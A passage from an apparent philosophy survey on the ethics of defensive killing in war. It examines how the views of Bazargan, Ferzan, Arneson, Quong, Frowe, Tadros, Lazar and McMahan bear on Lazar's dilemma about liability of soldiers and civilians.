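Bazargan argues that slightly responsible people are liable to less harm than fully culpable attackers. On his "complex account", a person is liable for no more than the harm she threatens multiplied by her degree of responsibility. A fully culpable attacker is 100 percent responsible, someone whom a tornado throws onto a bystander is not responsible at all, and the careful driver might be 5 percent responsible. The driver is therefore liable only to what we could do to someone who culpably threatened a harm 5 percent as bad as death, and Bazargan's example of such a harm is a broken wrist. We may not kill someone to stop her from breaking another person's wrist, so the driver is not liable to be killed.

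Killing a driver who is not liable to be killed could still be justified as a lesser evil if it prevented enough harm. Bazargan supposes that a fully culpable person is liable to ten times the harm she threatens, so a driver who is 5 percent responsible is liable to half the harm she threatens. If the pedestrian would lose sixty years of life, the driver is liable to a harm as bad as losing thirty. Assuming that she would also lose sixty years, killing her inflicts thirty years' worth of harm to which she is not liable. If a lesser evil has to prevent ten times as much harm as it causes, killing her would have to save 300 years of life, and it saves only sixty.

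Bazargan closes the gap by giving less weight to the harm that exceeds the driver's liability, because she is responsible for the situation and the pedestrian is not. Neither is liable to be killed, so either death would be unfair. But the pedestrian's death would be unfair in a second way, because a more responsible person would escape while he died. Bazargan does not set a rate for this discount. The table shows what different rates would imply, using his figures and assuming that the harms to several drivers add up.

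| Discount on the harm beyond her liability | Years of life that must be saved to justify killing one driver | Drivers one may kill to save one pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 0 |
| 80 percent | 60 | 1 |
| 90 percent | 30 | 2 |
| 95 percent | 15 | 4 |

The pedestrian may therefore defend himself only if the discount is at least 80 percent, which is large for such a slight difference in responsibility. But the account explains why he may not kill a long line of careful drivers. It also explains why the driver's estate should receive compensation, since killing her infringes a right she still has.

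Holding the driver liable at all may seem too harsh, since she did everything morally required of her. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, answers with an injured walker who breaks into an empty cabin to call for help and bandage his wounds. He acts permissibly, yet he owes the owner for the broken window and the bandages. So acting permissibly does not always free us from bearing the burdens our actions create. This supports limited liability like Bazargan's better than it supports McMahan's view, since paying for a window is a much smaller burden than being killed.

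Bazargan also changes the driver's case to answer the objection that the pedestrian took a risk too. In a poor village where cars rarely appear, a careful driver is much more likely to hit somebody than any one villager is to be hit. If she has a one in 10,000 chance of hitting one of 500 villagers, each villager's average risk is only one in five million. The driver might therefore be above the threshold for responsibility and the villager below it.

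In war, the hybrid account weakens both horns of Lazar's dilemma. If enemy soldiers are each 5 percent responsible for a separate threat to one person, and the discount is 90 percent, combatants on the just side could kill up to two of them for every innocent life saved. A war that had to kill 30,000 such soldiers to save 10,000 people would therefore be unjust. Some wars would pass this test, so the result is milder than pacifism. But the same ratio would apply to equally responsible civilians if killing them saved as many lives.

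Bazargan accepts another consequence that McMahan would dislike. If people may resist when others infringe their right not to be killed, then barely responsible people may fight back. A misled conscript could permissibly shoot at the just combatant who was permissibly shooting at him, which would restore some of the moral equality between combatants that McMahan rejected.

### Taking part in a joint enterprise

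On the complex account, someone who is barely responsible can be liable to be killed if enough lives are at stake. Bazargan imagines a careful driver whose volatile cargo is about to explode and kill twenty people. If she is 5 percent responsible, her liability is the same as if she were fully responsible for one death. So to apply the account to a soldier or civilian who plays a small part in a war that kills thousands, we have to know which deaths to count.

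Suppose that an unjust army of 100,000 will kill 1,000 innocent people. If each soldier is responsible only for an equal share, that share is a hundredth of a death, and 5 percent of it is negligible. If each is responsible for everything the army does, 5 percent of 1,000 deaths is fifty, and even a reluctant cook is liable to be killed. Bazargan thinks people who conspire to push a boulder onto someone are each responsible for the whole killing, because they cooperate towards a common goal. Anglo-American criminal law treats them in much the same way. But if the pushers act independently and no single push is needed, Bazargan thinks each may be responsible only for his own contribution.

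This makes collective liability an attractive way out of the dilemma. Soldiers fight together under a common plan, so the cook and the pilot could both be liable for what the army does, while a taxpayer who has not joined the plan could not. McMahan warns against making people liable simply for belonging to a group, which he says is how a terrorist comes to believe that an Israeli Jew is liable to be killed for being one. A theory of joint action can avoid that if it bases liability on what each person agreed to do. But it will then also make munitions workers liable if they make weapons to help win the war, and perhaps people who campaign for the war. It might also leave out a conscript who wants no part in the plan and does as little as he can.

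Citizens may also be partners in the war. On Ryan's view, as Frowe describes it, they authorise a war by giving it the support that makes it possible, even if they never vote for it. He argues that most American soldiers had little or no choice about contributing to the Vietnam War, while the American people had complete choice about authorising it. If he is right, it is unfair to protect the people who authorised the war at the expense of the soldiers they sent to fight it. Ryan probably overstates how much choice ordinary citizens had, since no citizen could have withdrawn the public's support alone. But anyone who holds the cook responsible for what the whole army does cannot easily excuse citizens on that ground.

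Lazar has appealed to collective action to explain why soldiers may be killed, and to respect for political self-determination to explain why civilians may not. Underwood (2019), in *Moral Reasoning and Action in War*, argues against both. He had fought in Baghdad as a US Army officer and felt that the people most responsible for the conflict were not the ones suffering its harms. He thinks appeals to collective action explain why soldiers are liable to such great harm only by tacitly relying on McMahan's comparison between individuals. On that comparison, a small degree of responsibility can make someone liable to very great harm if every other way of distributing the harm is worse. Underwood does not think a community's right to self-determination outweighs this comparison, because the community's victims also have a claim that the harm should fall on those responsible.

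## Replies that raise the bar or change what liability rests on

Anyone who thinks that the careful driver keeps her right to life has to explain what would make her lose it. One answer is that she must be to blame for the danger. Other philosophers base liability on how a person treats the people she endangers, or on who profits from the risk. Each answer changes which soldiers and civilians are liable, so each must be tested against Lazar's dilemma again.

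### Only the culpable

On the culpability account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, someone who poses an unjust threat is liable only if she is blameworthy for posing it, or at least open to moral criticism. In *Culpable Aggression* (2012), the legal philosopher Kimberly Kessler Ferzan, who defends this view, describes two ways to become liable. The first is to form an intention to kill someone purposely, knowingly or recklessly, without justification or excuse, when the victim can survive only by killing you. The second is to do something, again without justification or excuse, that you know may make someone believe he is in that position. In either case, he does not wrong you by using force to repel the attack he perceives. A robber who points a toy gun at a shopkeeper is therefore liable, although he threatens nobody's life.

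Ferzan thinks that when someone forfeits her rights in this way, the defender may kill as many culpable aggressors as he needs to, third parties may help only him, and he owes no compensation. Those consequences are appropriate for murderers, but they would be very hard to accept for a long line of careful drivers. Ferzan avoids that result by denying that careful drivers are liable at all, so she doesn't need a theory of how small injustices add up.

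The pedestrian then needs some other permission to save himself from even one driver. The escaped murderer's twin also needs one to defend himself against the terrified householder who lunges at him, because the householder has a complete excuse. McMahan gave up the culpability requirement partly because of that case, and it remains awkward for Ferzan.

Excused soldiers are a larger problem. An unjust combatant who reasonably believes his cause is just meets neither of Ferzan's conditions, because he has an excuse. The second condition might cover a soldier who never means to shoot but knows that his rifle and uniform make him look dangerous, if he has no excuse for being there, but it does not cover a deceived conscript. If there are many such conscripts, a just army will kill people who are not liable, and it cannot tell which ones they are.

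The culpability account works much better for civilians. Taxpayers and mathematics teachers do not intend to kill anyone. A munitions worker who knows that her country's war is unjust might be liable, if helping others to kill counts as killing, but few civilians are like her. Ferzan therefore avoids the conclusion that total war is permissible, but she must either find another justification for killing excused soldiers or accept contingent pacifism.

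### Culpable for what?

McMahan's main reply addresses an earlier version of Ferzan's view, on which an attacker's culpability triggers the right of self-defence. The attacker must actually be culpable, so a defender who reasonably but wrongly thinks that someone is culpable has no such right. If the attacker is culpable, however, the defender may act on his own beliefs about how much force he needs, even if those beliefs are false. Suppose a woman loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a man's head and starts to squeeze the trigger. He kills her, and the chamber turns out to have been empty. Ferzan thinks he was justified, because the woman's wrongdoing forced him to guess. This view is attractive because it makes the culpable person bear the consequences of the uncertainty she created.

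McMahan (2005), in *Self-Defense and Culpability*, imagines a version in which the woman is innocent. A villain has persuaded her that she is taking part in a psychology experiment, that the round is a blank, and that the man will only pretend to be terrified. The same villain has persuaded the man that she is a psychopath who likes to make people play Russian roulette. The man cannot distinguish this case from the first, so if the law should tell him that he may shoot in the first, it must tell him the same in the second. But on Ferzan's view he is justified only in the first.

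This part of the reply matters most for war, because a just combatant under fire is often in the man's position, unable to tell a fanatic from a deceived conscript. McMahan concludes that in both cases killing the woman is reasonable but objectively unjustified, because there was no bullet in the chamber, and that the man is fully excused. He admits that this strikes most people as odd. It means that he cannot offer just combatants certainty either, only the assurance that they acted reasonably.

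His other objections concern whether culpability is enough for liability. In one example, you know that a woman means to murder you, and you have secretly replaced her bullets with blanks. She corners you in an alley and fires. At the same moment, an unconnected sniper takes aim at you from a small basement window. You can survive only by shooting the woman so that her body falls in front of the window. She is culpable, but she poses no danger and is not responsible for the sniper. If her attempted murder still makes her liable, it is hard to say why an attempt she made yesterday, or a year ago against someone else, would not. The most extreme case is a driver who is lying to his wife over the phone as his car approaches you. He is culpable for the lies, but they plainly don't entitle you to shoot him.

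Ferzan therefore has to say what a person must be culpable for, and her 2012 conditions largely do so. The lying driver has formed no intention to kill, and someone who uses the woman's body as a shield is not repelling an attack by her. The conditions also seem to handle McMahan's case of the vicious pinch, in which a bad-tempered woman is about to pinch a man who had insulted her. He overlooks an easy retreat, absurdly believes she means to kill him, and crushes her skull while trying to knock her out. On Ferzan's earlier view he was justified, because the woman was culpable and his beliefs did not have to be reasonable. Under the 2012 conditions, she would be liable only if she knew that he might mistake the pinch for an attempt to kill him.

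McMahan's fairness argument gives him a principled reason for linking liability to an actual threat. But he is also drawn to the view that the woman in the alley is liable, and he admits that he doesn't know where to draw the line between her and the lying husband. So the objection is a weak reason to reject Ferzan's view in particular. It also doesn't show that blameless people are ever liable, which McMahan needs to show if just combatants are to fight the armies that real states send against them.

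### Fault and the order of who bears harm

In *Self-Defense and Culpability*, Richard Arneson (2018) defends a principle he calls "fault forfeits first". If someone must die, and one person is seriously at fault with respect to the situation and more at fault than anyone else involved, then other things being equal she should be the one to die. The principle uses fault to rank the people who might bear the harm. Arneson does not say that a person must be at fault before anyone may kill her, or that we may kill any number of guilty people to spare one who is less guilty.

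Arneson takes being at fault to mean failing to make a conscientious effort to work out what one owes others and to act on it. Someone who sincerely tries and gets the answer wrong is not culpable. This standard is generous to soldiers, because a recruit who thinks hard about his country's war and reaches the wrong conclusion is blameless, however bad the conclusion.

For Arneson, the person first in line to be killed need not be the one who poses the threat. Suppose you are driving up a mountain road and an innocent driver in an armoured vehicle is about to crush your car. On the shoulder, a man who hopes you will die is throwing snowballs at your windscreen to distract you, without effect. You could blow up the vehicle or swerve and kill the man. Arneson thinks you must swerve. The victim himself can also be first in line. In another example, a husband torments his wife with false accusations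 until she throws a punch, unaware that he has a condition that will make it fatal. Arneson thinks the husband may duck but may not save himself by killing her.

When nobody is at fault, as with the careful driver and the pedestrian, Arneson thinks both should have an equal chance of escaping the harm. Ideally they would toss a coin, as Lazar also suggested in 2009, though there is rarely time for that. Arneson adds that the pedestrian still has some right to defend himself. Arneson's position is more even-handed than McMahan's verdict.

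Arneson wants to avoid the pacifist half of the dilemma. He finds it highly implausible that misinformed soldiers who attack innocent people are immune from the violence needed to stop them merely because they are blameless. Yet his remarks about equal chances suggest that a just combatant has no better claim to survive than the blameless enemy he faces. The enemy's other potential victims could justify killing him, but only because his death would save more people, not because he is liable.

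If Arneson's principle means that an ineffectual man with snowballs should be killed before an innocent driver, it might also mean that a civilian who does what little he can for an unjust war, out of hatred, should be killed before a blameless conscript. Arneson accepts an equally uncomfortable result on the just side. Suppose the soldiers fighting for the just cause are acting out of race hatred, and killing some of them would advance that cause as well as killing blameless enemies would. Under his principle, they should shoot their hateful comrades.

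He does not want armies to work this way. People in danger usually cannot tell who is most at fault, and they are tempted to favour themselves, so the law may rightly play down culpability even though it matters in fundamental morality. This is a sensible position about law, but it leaves civilians with legal protection against attacks that would sometimes be morally justified if soldiers knew enough. Lazar found a similar kind of protection too weak.

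### Treating people as if they had no rights

Jonathan Quong thinks both sides base liability on the wrong thing. On the moral status account, which he defends in *The Morality of Defensive Force* (2020), people become liable by treating others as if they lacked rights that they actually have. More exactly, someone is liable when her act seems to threaten a right that another person has, and when the act is permissible on her evidence only on the assumption that the person lacks that right.

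The householder fits this description. His evidence permits him to lunge with a knife only because it suggests that the man at the door is a murderer who has lost his right not to be attacked. The twin still has that right, so the householder is liable even though he is blameless. The careful driver doesn't fit the description, because her reason for thinking that she may drive doesn't assume that pedestrians have weaker rights than anyone else. Quong argues that we have a right that others not do something risky only if we can reasonably demand that they not do it, and it would be unreasonable to demand that nobody drive with care. The risk is tiny and doesn't fall mainly on one group, any harm is a side effect, and everyone benefits, since even people who never drive get deliveries and lifts from friends.

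Quong still thinks the pedestrian may blow up the car. In his view, each of us has a personal permission to put our own survival first, and so to harm someone who is not liable when that is necessary to save ourselves, as long as we do not wrongly use her as a means. The driver has the same permission, so she may kill the pedestrian to stop him. Many people will find it strange that a motorist may shoot the man she is about to run over, but it follows if neither of them has lost any rights.

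In war, Quong's account seems to draw the line roughly where McMahan wanted it. Like the householder, a deceived soldier who shoots at just combatants thinks he may do so because he believes they have lost their rights. He is liable however good his excuse, so the just side may fight him. Most civilians do not act on that assumption. Quong's examples are a voter who foresees a very small chance that the party she supports will do serious wrong, and a Red Cross doctor who foresees that the soldier he saves may go on to kill unjustly. Quong thinks McMahan's account makes both liable, which he finds counterintuitive.

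Frowe replies that, on the responsibility account, the voter is liable only if the risk comes true and proportionate force against her would avert the harm. This is correct, but it offers the voter little reassurance in the wars that Lazar describes. The risk has already come true there, so her only protection is that killing her would achieve nothing.

Quong's account still leaves some overlap in liability between soldiers and civilians. A woman who makes shells for an unjust war presumably thinks she may do so because the people the shells will kill have no right against being killed. If that makes her liable, some civilians are legitimate targets in principle. If she is not liable, because she treats nobody in particular as lacking rights, the same reasoning exempts the carrier's cook. But the overlap is much smaller than under a low bar for responsibility, and soldiers who shoot are liable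 whether or not they have excuses.

Otsuka argues that Quong cannot distinguish the householder from the driver. If the pedestrian has no right that the driver stay at home because demanding this would be unreasonable, we should also ask what we could reasonably demand of the householder. All his evidence indicates that a murderer is about to kill him, so demanding that he do nothing would be at least as unreasonable. Quong's own method therefore implies that the twin never had a right against the attack, and that the householder threatened none of the twin's rights. Quong answers that what rights people have depends on what we can reasonably demand, but whether someone has lost a right depends on what he has actually done, because this gives people control over their rights. Otsuka responds that we care about control over our lives, and a person who never had the right has no more of that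 control than a person who loses the right by accident.

If Otsuka is right, a soldier whose government has deceived him threatens nobody's rights by shooting, and Quong is left with the pacifist half of the dilemma. One possible reply is that war carries a greater risk. Otsuka notes that innocent people are very unlikely to meet a reasonable but mistaken defender, but the chance is higher in war, where thousands of soldiers shoot on the word of governments that are often wrong. It may be reasonable to demand more caution of these soldiers than of a frightened man at his own front door. But their liability would then depend on how often people in their position are mistaken, rather than on whether they treat someone as if he had no rights.

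The personal permission would not justify the just side's fighting either. It lets a soldier save himself, but armies also bomb barracks and attack troops who pose no danger to the attackers. Enemy soldiers who were not liable would have the same permission to fight back, so it would give neither side an advantage.

### Whether the practice can justify the trip

Quong's verdict about the driver depends on the benefits of driving in general, because one trip to the cinema seems a poor reason to endanger someone. Frowe objects that the benefits of a type of activity cannot justify a particular instance of it. She limits her argument to risks that are side effects of an activity, which excludes cases like Russian roulette, where the risk is the purpose of the activity.

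Frowe thinks Quong measures risks and benefits differently. He judges the risk of each trip separately, since a driver cannot excuse herself for going out on an icy road by saying that driving is usually safe. Yet he counts the benefits of everyone's trips, including bus services and deliveries that have nothing to do with her evening out. Frowe gives the example of a surgeon who must switch on a light in the operating theatre to save a patient, although a power surge creates a one in 100 chance that this will give someone else moderate burns. If the surgeon may do this, it does not follow that a man may impose the same risk to light his hallway. He may not, even though other people's light switches save lives, because his act is not connected to theirs in a way that would extend their justification to him.

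Two drivers show what difference this makes. One is going to see a film, and the other is taking a badly injured passenger to hospital, which raises the passenger's chance of survival by fifty percentage points. As before, suppose that an hour of careful driving has a one in ten million chance of killing a pedestrian, and that ice raises this to one in 10,000. Suppose also that each trip takes an hour and that anyone who dies loses forty years of life. These numbers are invented.

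| Trip | Chance of killing a pedestrian | Expected loss of life to pedestrians | Expected benefit of this trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema, dry road | 1 in 10 million | about 2 minutes | an evening's entertainment |
| Cinema, icy road | 1 in 10,000 | about 35 hours | an evening's entertainment |
| Hospital, dry road | 1 in 10 million | about 2 minutes | 20 years of life |
| Hospital, icy road | 1 in 10,000 | about 35 hours | 20 years of life |

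On Quong's reasoning, driving to the hospital and driving to see a film have the same justification on a dry road, because both are prudent driving. On Frowe's reasoning, the hospital trip has a far stronger justification, and it is still justified on ice, when the film-goer ought to stay at home. But Frowe does not think a bigger benefit always permits a bigger risk. She suspects there is a limit to the danger we may impose on others unless we are trying to prevent serious harm.

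Her view has other consequences that Quong's lacks. If someone gets as much pleasure from riding a horse or shooting for sport as from the film, and the risk is as small, the activity is just as permissible, even though most people gain nothing from other people's hunting. A driver who goes round in circles for no reason and without enjoying it has no justification for imposing even two minutes' expected loss. And a man who drives with perfect care to murder his wife wrongs the pedestrians he passes on the way, though they may not kill him merely for exposing them to that risk.

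Someone might defend Quong by saying that we cannot check the purpose of every trip, so we do best to let anyone drive who takes care. Frowe answers that a good reason not to stop people from imposing risks does not show that the risks are justified. We might not ask drivers where they are going, out of respect for their privacy, but that doesn't make every trip's purpose a good one. Her answer seems right about what justifies a single trip. Quong could still say that rights must be general, so what I may demand of a driver cannot depend on her plans for the evening. Quong (2023), in *The Morality of Defensive Force*, an article that shares its main title with his book, replies to three other critics, Lars Christie, Lisa Hecht and Jonathan Parry.

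The table leaves out that the driver gets the pleasure of seeing a film while a stranger bears the risk. Frowe argues that a self-interested risk like this is generally permissible only if the person who takes it is willing to bear at least the foreseeable losses. The pedestrian has no right that the driver stay at home, but he has a right that she not kill him. If a motorist's brakes fail through no fault of his own and he damages a neighbour's fence, he owes her for the repairs, and Frowe thinks she could have done proportionate damage to his car to prevent the damage to her fence. In the same way, the pedestrian may blow up the car, and the driver may not fight back, because that would force him to bear the loss from her trip.

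Quong objected that defence is an unreliable way to shift harm. If a risk were permissible only because its victims could shift the harm back to whoever imposed it, and no more than, say, 40 percent of them could do so, we should forbid it in all other cases. Frowe answers that victims can either defend themselves or claim compensation afterwards, and that it does not matter how many do each. This works well for damaged property such as fences but less well for people, since nobody can compensate a dead pedestrian. Frowe herself notes that compensation often cannot make things as they were. She treats this as a reason to let victims defend themselves, but it also means that a victim who could not do so in time bears most of the harm from a risk someone else took for an evening out.

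If Frowe is right, the driver is liable. Her argument removes Quong's protection for risk-takers and returns to something close to McMahan's original view, so it offers no new way out of the dilemma. This is less of a problem for her than for McMahan, because she already accepts that civilians who contribute to an unjust war can be liable. Frowe suggests, however, that a paramedic may not have to bear the costs of driving to an accident, because the community has appointed her to carry out duties of rescue that everybody shares. A soldier could claim the same exemption, but the people he threatens in an unjust war belong to a different community, which did not appoint him.

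### People who profit from a justified risk

On Frowe's view, the driver must bear the harm whether she or the pedestrian is better off. Victor Tadros thinks who is better off can matter. In *Two Grounds of Liability* (2021), he argues that culpability and responsibility are separate grounds of liability, and that neither is always required.

Tadros first denies that taking a foreseeable risk is always enough to make someone liable. Suppose someone sees that you face a serious danger and, at considerable cost to herself, takes a smaller risk with your safety to remove it. You will be much better off than she is whatever happens, and you cannot consent but would if you could. Tadros thinks that if things go wrong, she is not liable to any harm to protect you from the danger she created.

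People who take risks for their own benefit are in a different position, particularly if they are comfortable and the people they endanger are not. Tadros argues that the well-off are sometimes justified in imposing small risks on people who are worse off. They may do so without blame, but if the harm is about to happen, they must make sacrifices to prevent it. In his example, I may keep a dog despite a tiny chance that it will attack my neighbour, but if it does, I have to accept some harm to protect him.

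This answers some of Burri's doubts about holding people to choices they made from unequal options. A rich man on a pleasure drive who is about to hit a poor pedestrian has a weak complaint if he has to bear the harm instead. It is less clear that a poor driver must bear it to spare a rich pedestrian, and Tadros does not claim that every justified risk-taker must bear the harm. He also thinks that harming a badly off victim may be a graver injustice, which would increase what others may do to the person who threatens the harm.

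He tests these ideas by asking which of two people should suffer when harming either would avert the same threat. Someone is individually liable if harming her would not wrong her when there is no alternative. She is selectively liable if she is the one we ought to choose. Johann and Karl race self-driving supercars near a valley where Vlad lives. The chance of causing a landslide is so small that the race is permissible. Karl agrees to race only because someone has secretly drugged him. The landslide begins, and shooting either car would stop it but risk seriously injuring the man inside. Neither man is to blame, yet it seems we should shoot Johann's car, because the choice to race was more fully his own.

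Culpability can make the same sort of difference when responsibility is equal. Two people are about to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that will kill five others. Both know what they are doing, and the push is wrong. One regrets the man's death and wants to save the five, while the other doesn't care about the five and is acting only out of hatred for the man. If harming either pusher would save the man, Tadros thinks we should harm the one who hates him.

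He uses a similar case against Quong's view that responsibility does not affect the limit on defensive harm. Two people are about to press buttons that will together launch a missile at five innocent people. One hates the five. The other is terrified of a gunman who is threatening to shoot her if she refuses. Both threaten the same rights, so on Quong's view they seem equally liable, and we could choose which one to harm by tossing a coin. It is much more plausible that choosing the terrified woman would wrong her. This example is stronger than Quong's two muggers because the coercion is severe and we have to compare the two attackers directly.

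An excuse therefore reduces a soldier's liability without necessarily removing it. A just army that could stop an attack by hitting either a unit of frightened conscripts or a unit of enthusiasts should hit the enthusiasts. Tadros's view can also explain why it is worse to target a conscript from a poor family than an officer who expects to grow rich from the conquest. McMahan could agree with much of this, since he already holds that just combatants should take more risk to spare less responsible enemies.

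But the choice in battle is often between one conscript and the people he will kill. Then we need to know how much harm the conscript is individually liable to, and Tadros says this limit is often vague, which is why he relies on comparisons between attackers. His dog owner plainly has to suffer something to save the neighbour, perhaps an injury, but nothing in the example shows that she has to die. So Tadros, like Bazargan with partial liability, can avoid setting a single bar that everyone must reach, but he has not yet shown that a just army may kill soldiers who have done little wrong.

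This protects civilians less than they might hope. If profiting from a risk matters, a comfortable citizen who knowingly supports an unjust war because it will lower her fuel bills may be a better candidate for harm than the conscript who fights it. Tadros also suggests that people who are not responsible for a wrong can sometimes be liable as a matter of fairness. When a society divides up its work, it would be unfair for all the burdens of wrongful choices to fall on those whose jobs require making them, because some professions would then be far more dangerous than others. A conscript, for example, could fairly ask why the citizens who left the fighting to him should bear none of its burdens. A soldier applying all this would have to know who was coerced, who was poor, who stood to gain and who acted from hatred, which is even more than he would need to know under McMahan's account.

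## Lazar's own answer: justified killing of people who are not liable

Most of the replies so far try to show that the people a just army kills on purpose are liable, at least under the right standard. Lazar thinks that no plausible standard will make enough of them liable. He agrees that killing people who are not liable violates their rights, so no real war is wholly just. But he thinks a weighty enough reason can sometimes override those rights, so a war can be justified without being wholly just.

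Lazar then has to say which reasons are weighty enough to justify killing people who are not liable. Saving a larger number of lives is an obvious candidate. In *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War*, he adds our duty to protect the people closest to us, which he thinks philosophers of war have neglected.

### Three meteors

An associative duty is one we owe to a particular person because of a valuable relationship, such as family, friendship or comradeship in arms. Lazar observes that soldiers commonly cite such relationships as reasons for fighting. In 1944, 568 American infantrymen who had fought in Sicily and North Africa answered a survey about what kept them going. Their most common answer was wanting to finish the task, followed by solidarity with their group and thoughts of home. Lazar admits that fighting for these reasons may be the sort of chauvinism that morality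 should condemn.

In his view, a close relationship strengthens a duty in two ways. It increases the cost we must bear ourselves, so a father should take a greater risk to save his drowning son than to save a stranger. It also gives the duty more weight against other people's claims. Most philosophers deny that it can outweigh a stranger's right not to be killed. Lazar argues that it can, using three cases in which a woman can deflect a falling meteor with a missile:

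1. A meteor is about to kill five strangers. If she deflects it, it will kill one other stranger.
2. One meteor is about to kill five strangers and another is about to kill her daughter. She has only one missile, and the meteor she deflects will land harmlessly in a field.
3. A meteor is about to kill her daughter. If she deflects it, it will kill a stranger.

Lazar thinks a mother should kill one stranger to save five, and should save her daughter rather than five strangers. So her reasons to save her daughter outweigh her reasons to save the five, which outweigh her reasons not to kill the one. It follows that she should kill a stranger to save her daughter. Lazar illustrates this with made-up weights of 1,100 for saving the daughter, 1,050 for saving the five and 1,000 for not killing the stranger.

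The argument is weaker if the mother is only permitted to save her daughter rather than the five. Perhaps morality just cannot demand such a sacrifice from her. In a parallel case that Lazar describes, I may save my own life rather than the lives of ten strangers, and I may kill two people by deflecting meteors from ten, but I may not kill two people to save myself. He answers that the mother's permission depends on what she owes her daughter as well as on what she would lose. That is true, but a duty may be strong enough to excuse her from rescuing five people without being strong enough to let her kill someone. Lazar's stronger version avoids this problem only for readers who agree that she must save her daughter rather than the five.

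### From parents to armies

Even if a mother may kill to protect her daughter, soldiers usually fight for other people's children. Lazar imagines a village of 100 families without a government. Raiders attack it, each with an innocent captive tied to his horse, so the villagers cannot fight back without endangering the captives. Lazar thinks they may fight back anyway, partly because of their duties to their families. Later they appoint their best fighters as a militia, and the raiders return. He sees no reason why the justification should disappear because some villagers now fight for the rest. Just as a creditor can authorise a bailiff to collect a debt, the members of a community can authorise soldiers to carry out duties of protection on their behalf.

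Lazar holds that these duties do not justify a war against an aggressor who threatens only a state's territory or political institutions, because such an aggressor does not threaten anyone's loved ones. They also do not justify opportunistic killing, which makes use of the victim. So a father may not kill a stranger and use the stranger's organs to save his daughter, and a society may not set up hospitals to do this for everyone.

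Unjust combatants have families and comrades too, and some of these people face harm to which they are not liable. Lazar concludes that unjust combatants can therefore sometimes be justified in fighting, which will trouble anyone who shares McMahan's views. This justification probably covers only genuinely defensive operations, and sometimes the best way for unjust combatants to protect their families will be to surrender.

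### McMahan's comment and Lazar's reply

In *Comment on “Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War”*, McMahan (2013) argues that the meteor cases have little to do with war. The mother in those cases redirects a threat that already exists, whereas soldiers almost always create new ones. Philippa Foot, who introduced the trolley problem, contrasted the runaway trolley with doctors who can save five patients only by releasing a gas that will kill another. Most people think we may divert the trolley but may not release the gas. Similarly, McMahan thinks the mother may not set off a bomb to destroy the meteor if the blast would kill a bystander. The stranger's death in the meteor cases is also a side effect of the rescue, while soldiers usually intend to kill the enemies they shoot.

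He adds that a soldier almost never knows that killing a particular enemy will save someone as close to him as his child. At most, the killing slightly lowers the risk to that person. A soldier may know that it will save a comrade, but McMahan thinks this rarely helps to justify the killing. If the comrade is a just combatant, the enemy who threatens him is already liable, so the soldier does not need the extra reason. If the comrade is an unjust combatant, he is himself liable to be attacked, and his bond with the soldier grew out of fighting an unjust war.

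McMahan's point about unjust combatants is persuasive. His point about just combatants assumes that every unjust combatant who threatens a just one is liable. Lazar denies this, and McMahan agrees earlier in the comment that some are not. McMahan concedes that associative duties may strengthen the case for killing those who are not liable, but he cannot find an argument for this in Lazar's article, and he seems to be right. Lazar shows at most that a parent may kill a stranger as a side effect, and then gives reasons why killing soldiers is less wrong than killing civilians. He does not show that the difference is large enough for a duty to one's family to justify killing a soldier intentionally.

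McMahan also objects to Lazar's claim that McMahan had accepted without question that everyone killed intentionally in a justified war is liable. He had written in 2005 that "not all morally justified wars are just wars", and that in rare circumstances the consequences can justify targeting innocent people. In the comment, he suggests that a just combatant might be justified in killing a slightly responsible enemy partly because the enemy is liable to some lesser harm and partly because killing him is the lesser evil. Bazargan gives a similar account.

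In his reply, published among the *Letters* of the Journal of Practical Ethics, Lazar concedes the misattribution. But he points out that until recently McMahan had reserved lesser-evil justifications for unusual catastrophes, which ordinary wars do not avert, and had relied on liability for everything else. McMahan now gives lesser evils a larger role, which Lazar calls "a welcome evolution, but an evolution nonetheless". By 2013, then, both accepted that a justified war may involve intentionally killing people who are not liable. They still disagreed about how many such people there are and whether unjust combatants could have the same justification.

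### Why killing civilians is worse

If a good enough cause can justify killing soldiers who keep their rights, it might also justify killing civilians. Lazar (2015), in *Sparing Civilians*, tries to block this conclusion by arguing that killing civilians is, with rare exceptions, worse than killing soldiers, even when none of them is liable to be killed. He calls this principle Moral Distinction and applies it to both sides in a war. He gives five arguments for it and treats none as decisive alone.

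One of Lazar's arguments is that killing civilians is usually unnecessary, and pointless killing is worse than killing that achieves something. Frowe reports that Lazar admits necessity "protects civilians least when they need it most", because attacking civilians sometimes works. Tadros (2018), in *The Moral Distinction Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, adds that the argument gives the opposite result for an unjust side. Nazi soldiers prolonged the war and shielded a genocide by killing Allied soldiers. Killing Allied civilians probably did much less to help their cause, so in that respect killing soldiers was worse.

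Lazar also argues that attacks on civilians are typically opportunistic, because they use people's suffering to break a society's will, while attacks on soldiers eliminate a threat. But killing soldiers also demoralises their comrades, and killing a munitions worker may stop her from supplying the army. Lazar answers that both kinds of killing mix opportunism with the elimination of threats, but that killing civilians is more opportunistic. In his review *Seth Lazar, Sparing Civilians*, Parry objects that nobody has explained how to measure the mixture, and notes that Lazar concedes this in *Strengthening moral distinction* (2018).

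Walen (2018), in *Eliminative Killing and the Targeting of Noncombatants*, doubts that mixed motives matter much. Frowe describes Walen's example of a bystander who diverts a trolley to save five people but is also glad that it will kill a man she hates. We may think badly of her, but it is hard to say that she violates the man's rights.

The argument from vulnerability is that soldiers have weapons, training and comrades who will take risks for them, while civilians are at the mercy of whoever attacks them. Lazar thinks having such power over people creates a responsibility towards them, and that killing them betrays it. McMahan finds this implausible because it implies that killing a just combatant with long-range artillery is worse than killing one in close combat. Tadros points out that civilians do not always face the greater risk. Bombing a large city may expose each resident to a small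 chance of death, while attacking a position on a battlefield exposes a few soldiers to a large one.

Lazar also argues that soldiers themselves have weakened their claims not to be killed, for example by choosing to expose themselves to danger. Many would rather the enemy attacked them than the people they are protecting. Lazar accepts that the choice makes little difference when a soldier had no tolerable alternative, as is true of many conscripts. Tadros objects that a just combatant's death makes defeat more likely, so the combatant may have good reason to prefer the deaths of a few civilians. We do not think murdering a police officer is less bad because she chose a dangerous job, and many people think it is worse.

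Tadros thinks a narrower principle is more plausible, namely that people fighting for a just cause will find it harder to justify intentionally killing civilians than soldiers. Lazar needs only this principle to answer the dilemma, because the dilemma concerns how to fight a just war. But it doesn't explain why unjust combatants should spare civilians, which Lazar also hoped to explain.

### Risky killing

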